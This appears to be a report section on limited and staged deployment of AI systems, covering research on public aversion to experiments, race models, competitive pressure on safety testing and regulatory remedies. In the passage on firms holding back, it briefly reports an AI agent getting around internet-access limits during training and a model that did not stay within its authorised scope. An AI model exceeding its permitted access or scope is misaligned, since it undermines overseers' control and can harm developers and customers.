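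In the first study, 413 people rated options for a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist that prevents deadly infections. On average, they gave 3.93 to printing the checklist on doctors' badges, 4.35 to hanging it on posters, and only 2.74 to an experiment comparing the two. The experiment's rating was much lower, about 0.9 standard deviations below the badges and 1.3 below the posters.

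Meyer and colleagues then tested seven topics outside hospital care, with 2,270 people. They found the effect in every topic except basic income, and it averaged 0.44 standard deviations across the other six. For the design of self-driving cars, one of the six, 12% of participants objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to the experiment comparing them.

Participants often explained their ratings of experiments by citing problems that the untested policies also had. In the four studies where the researchers classified these comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% said this about a policy imposed on everyone, although the descriptions didn't mention consent in either case. Another 24% objected to experimentation itself, for instance because it treated people as "guinea pigs". About one participant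 in ten thought that experts already knew, or should know, the right answer.

Education made almost no difference. Healthcare workers objected about as strongly as the public, with effects of nearly 0.9 standard deviations. The effect was weaker when the story took place in a walk-in clinic, where patients already got one drug or another depending on which doctor was free. It fell to 0.64 standard deviations in one sample and to 0.15, just short of statistical significance, in another.

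### The worst-arm reply

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that this pattern can arise even if nobody minds experiments. They imagined an experiment that gives people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't have dairy and another 30% can't have peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but the experiment is unacceptable to 60%. The fair comparison is therefore between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of whichever option they rated lower.

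Meyer and colleagues asked each participant about only one decision, so their data did not contain that comparison. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated it by pairing ratings of A with ratings of B. To make the pairs realistic, they asked 99 new people to rate both policies and measured how closely each person's two ratings agreed. Across the seven non-hospital subjects, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the worse policy, so the apparent dislike of experiments disappeared.

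They also objected to the medical stories because the hospital director who ran an experiment seemed to deny some patients a life-saving reminder for no stated reason, when he could have used both badges and posters. In six studies of experiments by companies, reported in *Critical Condition*, the same three researchers found that people accepted an experiment if they accepted every policy in it, even when the experiment involved deception or lacked consent.

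Meyer's group responded with a more direct test. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), they asked 1,955 people to rate all three options in one of five stories. The table compares the experiment's average rating with the average rating of each person's less-liked policy.

| Subject | Experiment | Less-liked policy | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
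|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.33 | 3.63 | 37% | 46% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.47 | 3.86 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.17 | 3.65 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.36 | 3.77 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.62 | 3.31 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five stories, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. This is a strict test, because the lower of two ratings is partly low by chance. The results for genetic testing and retirement plans are the most convincing, since the complaints about the medical stories don't apply to them. Overall, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. So the worst-arm explanation accounts for only some of the dislike of experiments.

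The exception was self-driving cars, the only AI product among the five. That is mildly encouraging for AI trials, though people still rated the experiment slightly below the average of the two policies. Participants judged short fictional stories, and the research predates ChatGPT. The stories also compared two new policies, while an AI trial more often compares a new system with current practice. Parents might accept a trial more readily if half the pupils carried on as before, or they might feel that those pupils had missed out.

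Dietvorst and colleagues advise leaving out any option that people would reject on its own. Heck and colleagues suggest presenting a trial as better than an untested policy, which they call "a shot in the dark". This might help, but people in the earlier studies were no happier with an experiment when they learned that everyone would later get whichever option worked better. Meyer and colleagues warn that officials who fear complaints may skip the trial or run it in secret. A secret trial would fail van de Poel's condition that people are informed, and would probably cause more anger if people found out.

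### What experts think of staged deployment

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked specialists about 27 ways to reduce large-scale harm from the most capable models. One was to begin with few applications and users and widen access as monitoring increases confidence in the model's safety. Of the 303 people approached, 76 completed the survey, and only 8% of those worked in industry. The researchers asked respondents to assume that the law required each measure, developers carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised it. Most real schemes can't meet all of these conditions.

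At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Many thought staged deployment would reveal problems early and give developers time to respond. Uuk and colleagues did not list staged deployment among the eight measures they recommended as priorities, which included independent audits before release and safety incident reporting. The published summary of comments doesn't include the number of experts who raised each objection to staging, so the objections can be judged only on their reasoning.

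Some experts argued that certain risks appear only when a system has more users, or more varied ones. They are right, so a government needs to keep monitoring the system after the last stage of deployment and keep the power to withdraw it.

Others pointed out that criminals can wait for the full release. Seeing little misuse in the first stage is therefore poor evidence about misuse later, and a decision rule should give it little weight. Hired experts can attack the safeguards during that stage instead, as they did before the release of Fable 5, though the later bypass shows they don't find everything. The delay also gives defenders time to repair their software. None of this helps much once anyone can download the model, and several experts said staging would not apply to open-source models.

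One expert worried that restricting early access creates inequality. A lottery among those who qualify would partly address this, as would a fixed date by which everyone else gets the system if it passes. Neither is enough if the first users gain a lasting lead, for example by winning customers from rivals who had to wait. In that case, the organisers could keep the first stage short or admit competing firms at the same time.

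The last objection was that a trial that finds no harm may reassure people falsely. Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing the highest rate of harm consistent with the result. They should also list the situations that never arose, such as encounters with school buses for a taxi that runs only at night. False reassurance does most damage when it leads officials to expand faster or check less than they would have without a trial. Several of the experts separately called for randomised comparisons of models already in use. If some sites went without the system for a while after it passed its first stage, such comparisons could still detect a harm that the first stage had missed.

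## How competition and commerce weaken limited trials

A site without the AI system provides a comparison for the trial, but the company selling the system earns nothing there. A company that holds its product back for a trial also gives rivals time to win its customers. These losses can lead a firm to skip a trial it would have run if every other firm had to run one too.

### Why a careful firm may launch anyway

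In an invented example, two firms have built similar AI tutors. Each can run a year-long trial or launch immediately. The table shows what a firm earns, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival runs a trial | Rival launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm runs a trial | 10 | 4 |
| Firm launches at once | 14 | 6 |

If the rival runs a trial, a firm earns 4 more by launching because it has the market to itself for a year. If the rival launches, the firm earns 2 more by launching because waiting would lose customers to the rival. Both firms therefore launch and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had run trials. This can happen even if both firms are sincere about safety. The table doesn't include any harm to pupils.

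A penalty of 5 for launching without a trial reverses the result. Launching then earns 9 against a rival that runs a trial and 1 against a rival that launches, while running a trial earns 10 and 4, so a trial is better either way. Any penalty above 4 would be enough, or above 8 if the regulator catches only half of the firms that break the rule. A penalty of 3 would work badly. Launching would still earn more against a rival that runs a trial (11 versus 10) but less against one that launches (3 versus 4), so one firm would probably launch while the other ran a trial. The firm running the trial would earn 4, less than the 6 it would earn with no rule, when both firms would launch.

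In a Fortune article (2026) about competition between countries, Babic and Wong instead compare AI rivalry to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but each can catch a rabbit alone. The tutoring market would resemble this if launching alone earned only 8, perhaps because schools distrusted an untested tutor. Each firm would then run a trial if it expected the other to do so, and launch if it expected the other to launch. The firms would need a reason to trust each other, but no penalty. Whether a penalty is needed therefore depends largely on whether customers care about testing.

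### Models of races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety level, wins. When µ is high, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners on safety. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

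If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each team chooses

s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Cutting safety by a small amount d raises a team's chance of winning by d/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which is an expected loss of d/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals this loss.

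The next table applies the formulas for three levels of knowledge, with µ set at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely when there are more rivals, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut corners on safety. Publishing trial results could therefore increase the danger, since they show rivals how good a product is. But teams in the model already know how much risk they are taking, whereas real developers often don't, and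 the main purpose of a trial is to help them find out. Publishing faults promptly and commercial details later would avoid some of the problem.

The model also assumes a single winner. An article in Lawfare objects that the race metaphor implies a finish line, which AI competition does not have. The objection seems right for tutoring software, because several firms can share the market and a late entrant can do well. Firms will still hurry if schools are unlikely to switch once they have bought a tutoring product.

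*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms deploy too early when the first to enter gains an advantage, especially if their technologies are closely related. But competition can also produce too little deployment, because firms may wait to learn from a rival's experiment instead of paying for their own. If ten firms offered AI tutors built on the same model, for example, the other nine could learn a lot from one firm's trial, so each would prefer that another firm run it. That is a good reason for a government or an industry body to pay for a shared trial. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn suggests that the balance between speed and safety may depend as much on economics as on technology.

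Governments face a similar problem. Guerreiro and colleagues cite an unpublished manuscript by Lian and Schaab, *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition* (2026), as showing how strategic interactions between countries shape their incentives to regulate. The two-firm table illustrates one way this could happen if the players are countries. A country that requires trials may lose developers to one that doesn't, and no higher authority can impose the penalty of 5. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such moves by firms regulatory arbitrage, and adds that an AI system can do harm far from the country that built it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments all say they support "responsible AI" while the idea of an arms race leads them to delay or weaken actual limits.

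### Hurried releases and weaker promises

Within three months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, Google had announced a rival, Bard, and Microsoft had put a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Microsoft admitted people from a waiting list, so this was a limited release. A week later, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023), the company wrote that the chatbot could become repetitive or give unsuitable answers in conversations of 15 or more questions. It soon limited conversations to five questions. Microsoft found this fault quickly and could easily correct it, which supports learning by release, but a few testers told to hold long conversations could have found it before the launch. Google made a smaller mistake, an error about a space telescope in a Bard advertisement, but lost more from it, as its parent company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day.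 Investors can therefore punish haste, at least when they can see the mistake.

By 2025, the pressure seemed to be affecting safety tests. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. But automating known tests doesn't shorten the time people need to think of new ones.

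Some developers' safety policies depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit the clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules.

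Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the two-firm example, a firm that waits while its rival launches earns 4 instead of 6, and the new policy avoids that loss. But if no developer has a significant lead and all of them have this policy, none will pause.

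### Firms that held back

Several firms held back in 2026, although the example implies that firms will always launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some training over the summer and a hold on the company's largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, the company paused other training of its most capable models and all use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

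OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest of these cases, because the company gave up a planned launch while its rivals kept releasing models. It does not show that firms will be equally cautious about every harm. A model that exceeds its authority can attack its own developer's systems or customers, so OpenAI had much to lose from releasing it. A chatbot that weakens pupils' maths mostly harms people who may never trace the harm to the company. OpenAI could also keep selling the earlier Astra, so waiting hurt it less than it would hurt a firm with only one product.

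Firms have asked for help in slowing down together. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. This looks more like a stag hunt than the original example, since each company seems willing to be careful if the other is. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a signatory that broke it would face embarrassment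 but no penalty.

### The case against slowing down

Not everyone in the industry agrees that it should slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had chosen on its own to delay a model. In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, Altman accepted that the risks were real but said the only proper way to address them was "to ship product and learn".

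The best argument against waiting is that delay also does harm. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save 200 lives a year if it works as intended, but cause 400 deaths a year if it has a hidden fault, which doctors would take three years to notice. A six-month trial that always gives the right answer would lead to 100 deaths through delay if the tool works, and prevent 1,200 if it is faulty. The trial saves lives on average if the chance of a fault is above about 8%. If doctors would notice the fault within three months without a trial, the chance would have to be above 50%. A developer that thinks faults are rare and easy to spot can therefore oppose a trial for the sake of patients as well as profit.

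Others fear losing ground to China. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) argues that Western firms are moving engineers and capital into compliance while Chinese competitors face no comparable burden at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China has regulated AI seriously since 2021, beginning with recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and has still become a strong competitor, though it does not claim that the rules caused this success. China's experience shows that regulation need not stop an industry from catching up. But China's most important rule, on generative AI, mainly enforces political control of content, so the country's experience is weak evidence of how much compulsory trials would hurt an industry.

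Trials may also protect large firms. A $2 million trial would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% for a start-up with $10 million. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that high compliance costs could stifle innovation. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules fits the worry that dominant firms will shape regulation to suit themselves. It also fits the two-firm example, in which even a firm that cares only about profit wants a rule that binds its rival. The details of a proposal are better evidence of whether it favors large firms than the motives behind it. For instance, a rule that lets small firms share a trial would do little to keep them out.

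### How sales shape the trial itself

Vendors who do run trials often choose where to run them and what to measure. Opower's choice of early sites made its energy-saving letters look more effective than they later proved, and the choice of outcome can matter just as much. Epic, an American maker of hospital-records software, sold an AI model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic told hospitals that the model's accuracy was 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an accuracy of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, where the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap, but hundreds of hospitals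 were already using the model.

Vendors rarely need stronger evidence to sell a product. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined 903 AI medical devices authorised in the United States. It found reports of clinical studies for 505 of them, and only about 2% of those studies were randomised. Many low-risk devices don't need a randomised trial, but 2% is a very small share for the sector that runs the most randomised trials.

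Failures often stay unpublished. The clearest evidence comes from drugs, because regulators hold records of trials that journals never reported. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the American regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials. Journals had published all but one of the 38 trials with positive results. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. Nobody can make the same count for AI pilots in schools or offices, because no regulator keeps a list of them.

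Organisations also commit themselves before the results arrive. Plans to expand both the AI stethoscope and Medicare's AI reviews came before the main results. Once an agency has signed a long contract and announced it, a bad result embarrasses the agency as well as the vendor.

Staff may come to rely on a tool during the trial, which makes the tool harder to withdraw whatever the result, as Italy's ChatGPT ban suggested. A vendor can encourage this reliance by offering the product free for the trial and charging once people have reorganised their work around it. The hospital or school then has to compare the price with the cost of changing back, even if the tool was never better than the old method.

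Customers can't always correct these problems by refusing to buy, because they may overlook harms to themselves, which economists call internalities. Suppose a tutor is worth £10 a month in saved effort but does £4 of damage to what the pupil learns. A family that knew this would pay up to £6, while one that didn't would pay up to £10. The developer earns more from the second family, so it has less reason to run a trial that might reveal the damage. Pupils in the Turkish maths trial overlooked damage of this kind. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such harms can separate the developer's interests from society's even more than harms to other people do, because the developer bears none of them.

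### Comparing remedies

The main remedies act on different problems.

| Remedy | Gives firms a reason not to skip the trial | Prevents flattering sites or outcomes | Reveals failures | Prevents expansion before results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval tied to results | Yes | Only if the regulator sets the design | To the regulator | Yes |
| Independent evaluators | No | Yes, if they control the design | Yes, if they can publish | No |
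| Registered protocols | No | Outcomes, but not sites | Yes, if reporting is compulsory | No |
| Payment by results | Partly | Only if the buyer measures them | To the buyer | Partly |
| Agreements between firms or states | Yes, while members comply | No | No | Only if they say so |

Requiring products to pass a trial before they can be sold is the most direct way to change a firm's choice between launching and testing. A firm then gains nothing by skipping the trial, and its rivals and foreign sellers face the same rule. The rule fails if the regulator lacks expertise, defers to the industry or has no authority over the product, as happened with the clinical assistant in Kenya.

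Many economists would prefer to make firms pay for harm after it occurs. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many cases. In its model, a technology that turns out to be harmful may still be worth having if it improves enough. A ban would give up that benefit, whereas liability leads firms to weigh the chance of harm when they choose what to develop and adopt.

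Whether liability deters a firm depends on how likely the firm thinks harm is. In the two-firm example, suppose a firm that launched a harmful tutor without a trial would be liable for 30. A regulator that puts the chance of harm at 20% expects the firm to pay 6, which is more than enough to deter it. A firm that puts the chance at 10% expects to pay 3 and may launch anyway. Guerreiro and colleagues accept, however, that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and both broadly agree about the risk. They also note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from company policies. Without insurance, a small firm may be unable to pay for serious harm.

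Rewards could work where penalties are politically impossible. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that positive incentives for safety are more realistic in the United States, where policymakers see AI largely as a contest with China. In the two-firm example, paying each firm 5 to run a trial would make testing the better choice whatever its rival did. This would cost the public 10, and firms could collect the money for very poor trials unless they had to use a comparison group and publish their results.

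Independent evaluators and registered protocols improve the evidence, but they don't oblige anyone to act on it. An evaluator should choose the sites, hold the data and be free to publish without the vendor's permission. Evaluators inside a company may see faults earlier than outsiders, but they may also become reluctant to offend the people they work with. Registration costs less than independent evaluation. If every public pilot had to register its planned outcomes before starting and report the results afterwards, researchers could at least count the missing ones. A health service or school system could require this in its contracts without a new law.

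Purchasers can move some of the risk to the vendor by paying for outcomes. A hospital might pay half the price at the start and the rest only if missed diagnoses fell by a tenth compared with hospitals still waiting for the tool. The hospital or an independent body would have to measure the result. In small trials, a useless tool can also appear to work by chance. If the chance is 5% at each hospital, a vendor that signs 20 such contracts can expect to be paid in full on one of them. A more serious danger, as in Medicare's test, is that vendors will pursue the paid outcome even when doing so harms patients.

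Agreements between firms can last if the firms compete repeatedly. Suppose two firms agree to test each new product. If either launches early, the agreement ends and both launch untested products from then on. A firm earns 10 each round by keeping the agreement, or 14 once and 6 in every later round by breaking it. Firms do at least as well by keeping it if they value each round at least half as much as the one before. The agreement fails if a single early launch could win the market for good, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Competition authorities may also object when rivals agree to delay products, so a government may need to approve or supervise the arrangement.

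Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact that can enforce itself, in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in exchange. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, are less hopeful and expect fragmented rules with occasional cooperation.

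Full agreement on rules would also make it harder to learn from limited deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that international coordination reduces regulatory experimentation. If every country allowed the same system in the same sector on the same day, researchers would have no country without it for comparison. Governments could instead agree that a powerful system must pass a trial before wide release, but let each country choose the sector and starting date. Firms would then have less to gain by moving to avoid a trial, and researchers could compare countries that started early with those still waiting.
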